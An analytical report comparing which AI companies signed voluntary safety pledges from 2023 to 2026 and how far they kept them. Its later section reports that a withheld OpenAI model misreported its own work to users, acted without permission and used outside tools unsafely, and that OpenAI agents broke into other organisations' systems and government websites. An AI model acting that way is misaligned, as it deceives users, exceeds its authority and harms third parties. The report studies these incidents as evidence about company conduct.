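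All ten companies joined the Seoul commitments, so joining doesn't distinguish them, although some then failed to publish a safety framework on time. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed every pledge.

Microsoft signed the EU code and stayed out of the 2026 accord, while Meta did the reverse. Something other than the companies' caution and the texts' strictness must have influenced at least one of them. If companies differed only in how much they would give up for safety, and pledges only in how much they demanded, any company that signed a demanding pledge would also sign every easier one. But whichever of these two texts is stricter, the company that signed it stayed out of the easier one.

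Without the accord, the table would show a simpler pattern. All four companies that signed the Paris Call had signed the whole EU code, and every company that signed the whole code had joined in Seoul. But ranking the pledges by this pattern would make the Paris Call the most demanding, which is odd for a declaration with no legal force.

### The two scopes of the 2023 commitments

Even two signatures in the same column can cover different things. The six companies in the table that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 promised to apply them to new models more powerful than the industry's frontier. Nvidia, which signed in September, promised to apply them to new models more powerful than its own best model.

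Suppose the industry's best model scores 100 on some test of ability, and a company whose own best model scores 60 releases one that scores 80. Under the September wording, the company has promised to red-team the new model and report on its limits, but the July wording doesn't apply because the model is still behind the industry frontier. For a company already at 100, the two wordings have nearly the same effect. Both would cover its next flagship at 120 but not a cheaper model at 90.

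Meta probably gained more from the July wording than the other large signatories did. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) describes the frontier in the text as GPT-4, the image generator DALL-E 2 and similar releases from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Meta's models were not among the examples. Meta had released Llama 2 three days before the announcement, and the first Llama 3 models, in April 2024, were clearly better than Llama 2 but by most accounts weaker overall than GPT-4. The September wording would have covered them, but the July wording arguably did not, so Meta could publish their weights without having promised anything about testing them.

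The word "current", which appears in both versions, makes the July promise even more ambiguous. If it refers to the frontier of July 2023, the promise came to cover more models over time, because within a couple of years most large new models were better than GPT-4. If it refers to the frontier on the day of each release, a company that always stays slightly behind the leader never has to apply the promise to any model. The ambiguity matters less for the September wording, since a company's new flagship is normally better than its last one on either reading.

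September signatories could still leave out their existing models and any new model that was not better than their best existing one. A company that built its products on someone else's model might never train a model the clause covered. In both versions, the limit applied mainly to promises about particular models, so a signatory still had to, for example, research risks to society, whatever it released.

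The White House wrote the change, presumably because most of the companies in the second round were behind the frontier and would otherwise have promised very little. Nvidia and Meta each signed the version offered at the time, so the difference is not evidence that Nvidia was more willing than Meta to accept a strict promise.

### How the 2026 accord came about

The September 2026 accord had a more unusual origin. The day after the signing, Gold (2026) traced it to Zuckerberg in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. Stan (2026) adds details from Politico in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign*. After speaking with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping, Zuckerberg talked to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump. Huang then helped gather support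 for the draft among the lunch guests.

Politico's account relies on five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

The signatories had at most about a week between the state dinner and the lunch to consider the accord's internal controls, outside audits and board committee. They have since agreed on deadlines, but LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. The signatories have also not yet fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news item that draws on Semafor's reporting.

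### Signing one's own text

A company that writes an accord can set each requirement at a level it already meets or was going to meet anyway. Signing then requires almost nothing extra of the company, so by Spence's reasoning it reveals almost nothing about what the company would give up. Meta's signature therefore deserves less weight than the others. Nvidia's may not deserve much more, since Huang reportedly helped with the text and recruited other signatories.

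On this view, Meta's two decisions are consistent. Meta lobbied over the EU code but refused the final version, which independent experts wrote. It signed the accord, which its own chief executive drafted. An outsider can infer that Meta prefers terms it has set, as most companies presumably do.

The draft is somewhat better evidence than the signature. Zuckerberg could have left out the outside auditor, as an executive who wanted the emptiest possible pledge probably would have. But he also told reporters that he wanted "an accord that the whole industry could come to". A text written so that everyone can sign it is meant to produce a pooling outcome. That may be a sensible way to start raising standards across an industry, but the signatures are then poor evidence of which companies already have high standards.

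Zuckerberg may also have been thinking about the alternatives to the accord. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reported in early September that Zuckerberg had called Trump about a proposed AI regulator, which industry rather than government would have run under either design then being considered. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump continued to oppose.

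In 2023, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* promised that President Biden would prepare an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation. Unlike companies signing in 2026, which might have hoped to avoid binding rules, those signing in 2023 could expect such rules to follow.

That hope may not have been very strong. Three days after the lunch, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress, and the Democrats have since won control. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force. A company that expects a law can use a voluntary text to propose the law's initial terms.

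OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed a text that another company had reportedly drafted, so their signatures could in principle be more informative. But they agreed to it at a lunch with the president, where a refusal would have been conspicuous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said after the meeting that AI had "very real risks" and that ways of dealing with them were still being discussed, so he evidently signed without thinking the accord had settled the matter.

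### The two guests that did not sign

Microsoft and Amazon could have signed the accord but didn't, and neither appears to have explained why publicly. Their absence doesn't show a general dislike of safety obligations, because both had signed all three chapters of the EU code. The code's safety chapter seems more demanding than the accord, which is one page long and carries no penalties.

Haste might explain why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign on the day. Companies of this size normally want their lawyers to read a promise before anyone signs it, and Jeff Bezos no longer runs Amazon from day to day. But Satya Nadella does run Microsoft, and OpenAI signed without its chief executive. When the White House task force met the accord's signatories again on 3 December, more than nine weeks later, they were the same six companies. If Microsoft and Amazon had only needed more time, at least one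 of them would probably have joined by then, assuming the accord was still open to them.

They may have objected to a particular term, perhaps the board committee, because a listed company's directors could be sued for ignoring warnings they had promised to review. But Google, Meta and Nvidia are also listed, and they signed. Microsoft and Amazon may also have thought the accord too weak to be worth signing, or been reluctant to endorse a competitor's draft. Without a statement from either company, there is little reason to prefer one of these explanations.

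Microsoft's later conduct helps a little, because it signed the Paris Call six weeks after the lunch and so had not stopped signing voluntary pledges. Amazon signed neither, and it is also missing from the EU's 2026 labelling code, but it was evidently willing to sign a pledge for Trump. In March 2026 its cloud business signed another White House promise, on shielding households from the electricity costs of data centres. In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), the head of that business said Amazon was "proud" to have done so.

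### The Paris Call

*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that around 50 people, many by video, took part in the meeting that produced the Paris Call. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft's president Brad Smith. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone, but the first list had only six countries and ten companies on it.

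The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) has three parts. Governments, researchers and developers agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They accept responsibility according to their role in the industry. They also agree to share information about serious incidents, including "precursor signals" that come before any harm.

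Developers alone promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to make sure they can shut down any model they run themselves, including models still in training or used only by their own staff.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacks teeth. This seems fair, since the text has no deadlines or penalties and, as Stanciuc points out, sets no shared limits on risk. The shutdown promise is weaker than it sounds because it covers having a way to switch a model off, but not when to use it. The Seoul signatories went further by agreeing not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. Five of the ten companies on the first Paris list (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) had already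 made that promise in Seoul, so the Paris Call added little for them on when to stop.

One sentence looks more demanding. It commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent outside evaluation. Where no such standards exist, there is nothing to comply with, and in the EU much of this is already law. But the sentence isn't limited to one country or to existing rules. A cautious lawyer could read it as an open-ended promise to accept government supervision, which goes beyond anything reported from the White House accord.

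Google and Meta do not appear to have said why they did not sign, and it isn't clear whether either took part in the meeting. Meta's practice of publishing model weights doesn't convincingly explain its absence. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which also publish weights, signed, and so did Hugging Face, whose platform distributes other developers' weights. Developers who sign need only acknowledge the risk that people will strip the safeguards out of open models, and the shutdown promise covers only operations that a developer controls.

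Official copies of the declaration differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies, including Sakana AI of Japan. The Dutch copy, published the next morning, leaves out Sakana AI and adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the governments. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian copy does not. These differences may be clerical, but they are a reason not to read too much into single words that a chief executive is supposed to have endorsed. According to the Canadian page, the declaration remains open to new signatures.

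### The Dumfries House Principles

Early in December 2026, several developers agreed to another set of promises, under the patronage of King Charles III. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that holds conferences on relations with the United States, drafted the ten Dumfries House Principles. Two months of talks followed the king's invitation to participants to come to Dumfries House in Scotland. Developers are to make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design", keep it under human control and protect the environment. LaCasse writes that it is unclear how far the principles bind anyone.

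The reported signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. That list may be incomplete, so it is too early to conclude that Amazon, Meta or xAI did not sign. The signatures of Google and Nvidia are more informative, because neither firm had signed the Paris Call a few weeks earlier. Both were willing to endorse general principles about safe AI at a European ceremony, at least when the host was a king, who had no power to regulate them.

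### Four explanations

OpenAI and Anthropic may have signed everything because they are the most careful companies in the table, but a company that saw no downside to signing would do the same. Both also had a reason to look cooperative in the autumn of 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Microsoft could be just as careful and not have signed the accord because it found it inadequate. Meta and xAI signed fewer commitments, which might reflect less concern for safety, but xAI accepted the chapter of the EU code that deals with safety most directly.

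The burden a text places on its signatories explains Meta's and Nvidia's choices fairly well. Both signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the accord, none of which is backed by a regulator, but not the code, which is. Burden explains Microsoft's and Amazon's choices much less well, since both signed the code but not the less demanding accord. Google also signed the code but not the Paris Call. The benefits of signing may matter here as much as the burden. Signing the code made it easier for Google to prove that it complied with the AI Act, and the Paris Call offered no comparable benefit.

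Relations with the host government fit more of the table. Meta, Nvidia and xAI all signed Trump's accord, and none of them signed the whole EU code or the Paris Call, which the United States also declined to sign. Mistral, a French company, signed both European texts. Zhipu has been on an American trade blacklist since January 2025, so it was unlikely to attend a White House lunch. But other explanations can also account for these companies' choices, and some cases fit poorly. Amazon signed Trump's electricity pledge but not his accord, and Meta signed the EU's labelling code.

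Anthropic's signature is also hard to interpret. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reported in June 2026 that the Trump administration had issued a directive to stop foreign nationals from using the company's newest models. Anthropic signed the accord three months later. It may have hoped to repair its relationship with the administration, in which case the host government mattered a great deal, or it may have wanted outside audits. OpenAI's signature in Paris is a little easier to interpret, since Altman had called at the same June summit for an international forum on AI rules and said that safety should not be left to technology companies.

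A company's place in the supply chain matters most clearly for Nvidia. It makes some models but earns most of its money selling chips to other developers, so audits of frontier models would fall mainly on its customers. It also benefits when those customers keep building, and a voluntary accord is less likely to slow them down than a strict law. Huang said after the lunch that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", a view that suits Nvidia's commercial interests.

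The same explanation works less well for Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments as developers themselves. Both rent out computing power and sell access to other companies' models, so they might have seen the accord as a matter for the laboratories that train the most advanced models. But Google signed it despite also having a large cloud business.

No single explanation covers all ten companies, and combinations of explanations fit too easily. Eight of the companies are American. Five of those eight signed the whole EU code, and the two that stayed out of the accord are both among the five. This overlap is only weak evidence that companies which accept European regulation are wary of Trump's alternative. Two companies picked at random from the eight would both come from that group of five in 10 of the 28 possible pairs, or 36% of the time. The three American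 companies that signed the Paris Call are also among the five, which would happen by chance 18% of the time.

Even these figures hold only if the companies decided independently, and they didn't. Huang was recruiting signatories among the guests, Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. With so few companies, an observer can also find some factor that perfectly fits almost any pattern after the fact. For example, Microsoft and Amazon were the only two of the eight American companies that stayed out of the accord, and they are also the only two with headquarters in the Seattle area, though location presumably had nothing to do with their decisions.

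Later signatures could distinguish between some of these explanations. Relations with Washington would look more important if Google joined the Paris Call soon after the American government did, and less important if it joined while Washington still refused.

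## Whether signatories did what they promised

A company's reasons for signing a pledge are mostly guesswork, but some of its later actions are on record. The record is fullest for the oldest pledge, the White House commitments of 2023. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, 17 months after the first seven companies signed.

### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues assessed companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, looking for a document in which each company showed that it had done what the indicator described. They accepted only material from the company itself, such as research papers, usage policies and model documentation, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two team members independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. The two agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team attributes much of the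 initial disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (both 67%). None of the other ten companies scored above 53%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had had at least 15 months. Each indicator is worth about three points, so OpenAI met 21 more indicators than Apple but only one more than Anthropic, a difference that means very little.

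The averages for the eight commitments vary even more than the averages for most companies.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other signs of AI origin | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Sharing information | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
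| Help with society's large problems | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 0 | 11 |

The top score is misleading. Eight companies got full marks for watermarking because they made no image or audio models and so had nothing to watermark. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average falls from 53% to about 47%.

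The lowest score also has a problem. Wang and colleagues report it as 17% in their abstract, with 11 companies at zero, but as 23% in their detailed results, where the software company Palantir has full marks in the grid of scores. Palantir's three points account for the difference, raising the total from 8 out of a possible 48 to 11. In either version, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that showed how they protected their model weights. Some may have had good reason not to, because a detailed description of a company's defences can help a thief. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so it was possible to publish something.

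These scores measure disclosure, which can make a company look better than its conduct warrants. OpenAI and Microsoft got full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Yet a year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models, and that Microsoft's excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in the article, thought the promise was so vague that even these schemes arguably fulfilled it. The companies may have widened their schemes before the end of 2024, but a yes-or-no score would not distinguish a narrow scheme from a broad one.

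OpenAI also got full marks for red-teaming. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in one week. According to a whistleblower, OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The score and the report can both be accurate, because the indicators cover whether a company tested and for which risks, but not whether it gave the testers enough time.

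Judging a company only by what it discloses can also make it look worse than it is. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has tested whether its models can hack or copy themselves, without publishing the results. DeepSeek never signed the White House commitments, but if it had, Wang and colleagues' method would have given it no credit for those tests.

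### Signing every promise and acting on some

Any company that wanted to sign in 2023 had to accept all eight commitments, but the scores suggest that many then chose which to keep. IBM, for instance, met six of the seven indicators for public reporting but none of the eight covering red-teaming, protecting model weights and rewarding people who report flaws. Anthropic received full marks on five commitments and zero on helping with society's large problems.

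Companies did best where keeping a promise also helped sell the product. All 16 described what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had red-teamed for every kind of risk named in the commitments, or that they had an agreement to share non-public information with the government. No company met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology.

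IBM still appeared on the same list of signatories as OpenAI. A team of researchers needed two years to find out which promises each company had documented, and they still could not tell whether a company had decided to skip a promise or had kept it privately. Some scores of zero also reflect commitments that fit the company badly. For example, Meta had less to gain from describing how it guarded its model weights because it was giving many of them away.

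Companies could be selective even within a single indicator. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although its encrypted messaging makes images of abuse harder to detect.

### Why the first signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

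These two findings are almost the same, because the first seven signatories were the Forum's six members plus Inflection. Only Inflection can help separate early signing from membership. It scored 37%, below the second-round average, so signing early doesn't seem to have made much difference by itself. But Inflection is a poor test, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024 and what remained had little reason to document its safety work.

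Membership of the Forum might help a company keep its promises, because the Forum publishes technical reports partly for this purpose and members share information about risks through it. But membership also raises a company's score directly. One indicator is whether the company belongs to a forum that shares information on risks, and most of the companies that met it did so through their membership. That accounts for one of the roughly ten indicators in the gap between the average member and the average non-member.

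Most of the gap is probably a selection effect. The White House approached the leading developers first, and these companies already had large safety teams and published long reports on their models. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to the commitments. Their automated search covered documents from the beginning of 2023, so a company could get credit for work finished months before it signed. The American electric utilities that joined their climate programme early had likewise invested more in pollution control beforehand.

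The scores allow comparisons between signatories, but they don't show how much of the 53% resulted from the pledge. Nobody scored the same companies on the same indicators before July 2023, and there is no group of similar companies that the White House did not approach.

### The Seoul deadline

The main Seoul promise is easier to check, because the companies all promised to publish the same kind of document by the same date. The best record is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. The latest count, from December 2025, divides the 20 signatories like this.

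| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM had summarised its existing practices for governing AI, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. In an earlier edition of its analysis, METR (2025) described both as "similar documents" published in response to the Seoul commitments. A generous count would therefore include 14 companies, though neither document sets out how the company will handle severe risks from its most advanced models, as the Seoul text asks.

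Three of the 12 frameworks predate the Seoul summit. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies by then. The other 13 original signatories still had to write one. Seven did, two published something narrower and four published nothing.

Seven of 13 companies kept their promise to write a framework. That is a mediocre result for a promise to produce a document, but it is some of the better evidence that a pledge changed what companies did. Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published their frameworks in early February 2025, around the start of the Paris summit, which was the deadline. They could have published in any month if they had planned to write one anyway, so the deadline evidently affected the timing. Without it, some of the companies may well not have written a framework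 at all.

xAI met the deadline with a draft. It published the draft on 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened, and promised a revised version within three months. The draft covered only future models that xAI was not yet developing, and the three months passed without a new version. The final framework has the date 20 August 2025 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison of eight developers' policies with the EU code. By then xAI had signed the code's safety chapter, and the law behind that chapter had applied for 18 days. The Seoul deadline was enough to get a draft out of xAI, but the final version may owe more to the EU.

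A framework published after December 2025 would also be weaker evidence that a firm kept its promise, because a California law, SB 53, has required large developers of frontier models to publish and follow one since 1 January 2026.

Some of the frameworks also appear to lack parts of what the companies promised. The Seoul signatories had agreed to set thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that nine of the 12 frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine include conditions for halting a model's release, and eight include conditions for halting its development. Only six (those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have all three. On METR's reading, 14 of the 20 signatories had not put the central promise fully into writing a year and a half after making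 it. METR's categories don't match the Seoul text word for word, so a few of the 14 could dispute this.

Original Seoul signatories that had also signed in Washington were more likely to publish a framework, but the difference could be due to chance. Seven of those nine companies published one, compared with three of the other seven. If the ten companies that published had been chosen at random from the 16, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur 18% of the time. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is a better predictor, since all six members published, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But testing several ways of dividing 16 companies makes it likely that at least one will appear predictive by chance.

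### Mistral and Meta

Mistral AI agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but METR's index still listed it among the six companies without one in December 2025. Four months earlier, Mistral had signed all three chapters of the EU code. Zhang and colleagues explain that the third chapter commits signatories to having a safety and security framework before they place a model with systemic risk on the market.

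Mistral may have written a framework that the public can't see. The code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. If Mistral gave its framework only to the AI Office, it would have kept its promise to the EU but broken its Seoul promise to publish one.

Mistral may instead have concluded that none of its models carried systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model does if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, but a provider can argue against the presumption. If Mistral took that view, the safety chapter would have required little of it so far, and its signature on that chapter would be closer to Fastweb's than to OpenAI's. Or Mistral may not have got round to meeting its Seoul commitment, since nobody penalises a company for missing the deadline. An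 outsider has no good way to choose among these explanations.

Meta published a safety framework but refused to sign the EU code. The Future of Life Institute dates version 1.1 of Meta's framework to 14 July 2025, four days before the refusal. The framework is one of the six with thresholds and both kinds of halting condition. Someone judging by the list of EU signatories would have expected Mistral, not Meta, to have published a safety framework.

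This doesn't mean Meta is more careful than Mistral, because the AI Office may have seen far more from Mistral than the public has. But signing the full code is a poor substitute for evidence that a company kept its last promise. A regulator oversees Mistral's promise to Europe, out of public view, whereas nobody enforced the promise it made in Seoul, even though it was easy to check. A company with limited staff and no particular ill will might attend to the first and forget the second.

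### How a vague framework protects its author

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its published framework. The researchers, from the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

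These figures are not comparable with the much higher 53% average for the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues measured companies against their own promises, while Stelling and colleagues measured them against what a nuclear operator might do, which no AI company had promised. A company could keep every promise it made in Seoul and still score below 20%. A fairer benchmark might be a framework that matched the best company on each criterion, which would score 54%.

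All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, but their wording matters more here than the scores. They tend to describe unacceptable risks with words such as "severe", without giving any measurement. Most also make major steps, such as pausing development, optional with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who would make the final decision.

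Suppose a framework says the company may consider a pause if a model poses a severe risk, and the company then releases a model that alarms outside experts. To show a breach, the experts would first have to prove that the risk was severe. Even then, the company could answer that it had considered a pause and decided against one. A framework that banned releasing any model above a fixed score on a named test would leave much less to argue about.

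METR observes that xAI relies on numerical benchmarks more heavily than most developers, which ought to make its framework easier to check. But xAI says it "may utilize" these thresholds and procedures, and numbers don't help if the company isn't bound to use them.

Several companies also measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. If every developer lowered its standards a little each year, each could truthfully say that it had added hardly any risk, and none would have broken its framework. Some frameworks have become weaker since their first versions.

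Vague wording is poor evidence that a company is careless. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes down an exact limit is easier to fine than one that promises to act appropriately, so lawyers would probably advise careful and careless companies alike to keep the wording vague. The researchers also allow that some flexibility makes sense while the science is unsettled.

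The frameworks also contained little about who checks the company's work. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. The White House accord of 2026 focuses on these checks, so hiring an auditor could be a real change for some of its signatories.

### Signatories compared with companies that did not sign

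The scores so far compare signatories only with one another. To learn whether signatories behave better than other companies, researchers also need to score companies that did not sign, and few studies include them.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible starting point. It presents a benchmark from Bundesdruckerei, the German state printing company, that is meant to help public bodies choose a language model. The benchmark covers 39 models and includes tasks such as summarising documents. It also rates how transparent each model's provider is.

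A small gap in those ratings between companies that signed the EU code and those that didn't wouldn't show that the code is useless, because both groups have the same legal duty to document their models and would get similar ratings if everyone obeyed the law. A company with several models in the benchmark would also count several times, leaving fewer than 39 independent cases.

The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers, four that had signed the code's safety chapter and four that had not. All four signatories (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI) had a published framework. Among the non-signatories, Meta had one, but the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu did not. But three of the four signatories had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, more than a year before the code was available to sign.

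Seven of the 16 companies scored by Wang and colleagues later signed the whole EU code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. These seven averaged 68% on the White House commitments, compared with 42% for the other nine. The EU code cannot have caused the difference, because the scores stop in December 2024 and the code came out in July 2025. The difference is a selection effect, in that companies that had documented more of their earlier promises were more likely to sign the next set.

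Much of the gap again comes from membership in the Frontier Model Forum. Among members, the five that signed the code averaged 76%, and Meta, the only one that refused, scored 67%. Among non-members, the two that signed, Cohere and IBM, averaged 48%, and the eight that didn't averaged 39%. Signatories still scored nine or ten points higher in each group, a difference of about three indicators. But only one member refused and only two non-members signed, so one unusual company could account for either difference.

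If the difference is real, a full signature on the code is a mildly good sign about a company even if signing changed nothing, because it helps an observer guess which companies already had their paperwork in order. It helps less with the well-known developers, whose paperwork anyone can read directly.

### The model OpenAI held back

All of this evidence consists of documents, which cost a large company little to write. OpenAI took a more expensive step on 28 September 2026, when it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

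The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse in two respects: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

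Ee and O'Brien noted that the 2023 White House commitments did not tie red-teaming results to the decision to release a model. In this case, the tests stopped a launch that was weeks or perhaps days away. An outsider can infer from this, but not from a signature, that OpenAI ran tests capable of producing a bad result, that the testers had some influence, and that the company would give up at least a few weeks of sales of a stronger product when they objected.

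It is harder to say how much OpenAI gave up by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so its customers already had something new. OpenAI also planned to put the effort into later models that it expected to be even more capable. The loss was probably a delay, and a company whose newest model was older would have lost more by waiting.

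Under Spence's condition, holding back the model reveals concern for safety only if a careless company would have been less willing to do it. A careless company might have held this model back too, because businesses don't want software that misreports its own work or uses their accounts without permission. Holding back a model that might help a stranger build a weapon would be stronger evidence, because most of the harm would fall on people who are not customers.

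The timing also gave OpenAI other reasons to be cautious. Its models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its defences. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models again in September, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Two weeks before the announcement, the European Commission had publicly told OpenAI to fix its problems. The announcement also came the day before the lunch where Trump and the six companies agreed to the White House accord. Another incident that week would have been exceptionally damaging for any company in OpenAI's position, even one that cared little about safety for its own sake.

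Still, no pledge clearly obliged OpenAI to do this. In the version of its safety framework that METR reviewed in December 2025, OpenAI set thresholds for three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The thresholds did not cover deceiving users or exceeding instructions, so a close reader would not have expected these failings to stop a release. OpenAI seems to have been stricter here than its published promise required.

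Almost everything outsiders know about the episode comes from OpenAI, which has not usually announced every model it decides not to release. Other developers may have dropped models without telling anyone. A competitor that released everything on schedule that autumn might have had safer models, weaker tests or looser standards for release, and its customers could not tell which.

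## Withdrawals and rewritten promises

OpenAI did more than its published framework required when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies can also weaken their promises. No major AI developer appears to have formally withdrawn from the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments or the EU code, but developers have edited web pages, revised policies and missed deadlines while remaining signatories.

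### Four ways out

A formal withdrawal is the easiest exit to recognise, because the company tells the host government that it no longer accepts the text. Only the EU code provides for formal withdrawal, which the European Commission allows at any time. Some of the eight small firms missing from the EU list may have withdrawn this way, but the Commission has not said so.

A company can also remove a pledge from its website. The pledge doesn't change and the company's name stays on the government's list, but customers, journalists and the company's staff will find it harder to discover the pledge and ask about it.

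Rewriting the document that sets out how a company will meet a pledge can matter much more, because most of what a Seoul signatory has promised is in its own safety framework. A company that weakens its framework is still a signatory, but it is now committed to less.

A company can also let a deadline pass, like the six Seoul signatories that METR still listed without a framework in December 2025. Outsiders can't tell when such a company has abandoned its commitment, because a company that is late looks the same as one that has given up. Suppose half of the companies that miss a deadline still intend to publish, and each of these has a 10% chance of doing so in any month. After ten months, about 35% of those that intended to publish would still be silent, along with every company that had given up. The chance that a silent company still intended to publish would have fallen from 50% to about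 26%.

### Anthropic's website in March 2025

In early March 2025, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from its Transparency Hub, a web page previously called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments". According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the missing commitments included promises to share information about managing risks across the industry and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic had left up its promises about AI-generated sexual images.

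Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the edit "isn't a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. He said Anthropic still followed the White House commitments.

A clumsy reorganisation of the page explains Anthropic's deletions at least as well as the obvious political motive does. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI about six weeks earlier, and several technology companies were deleting language about diversity from their websites. A company might well have preferred not to advertise promises about bias that it had made to Biden. But Anthropic also deleted the promise to share information about risks, which was hardly controversial, and kept another promise from the Biden years.

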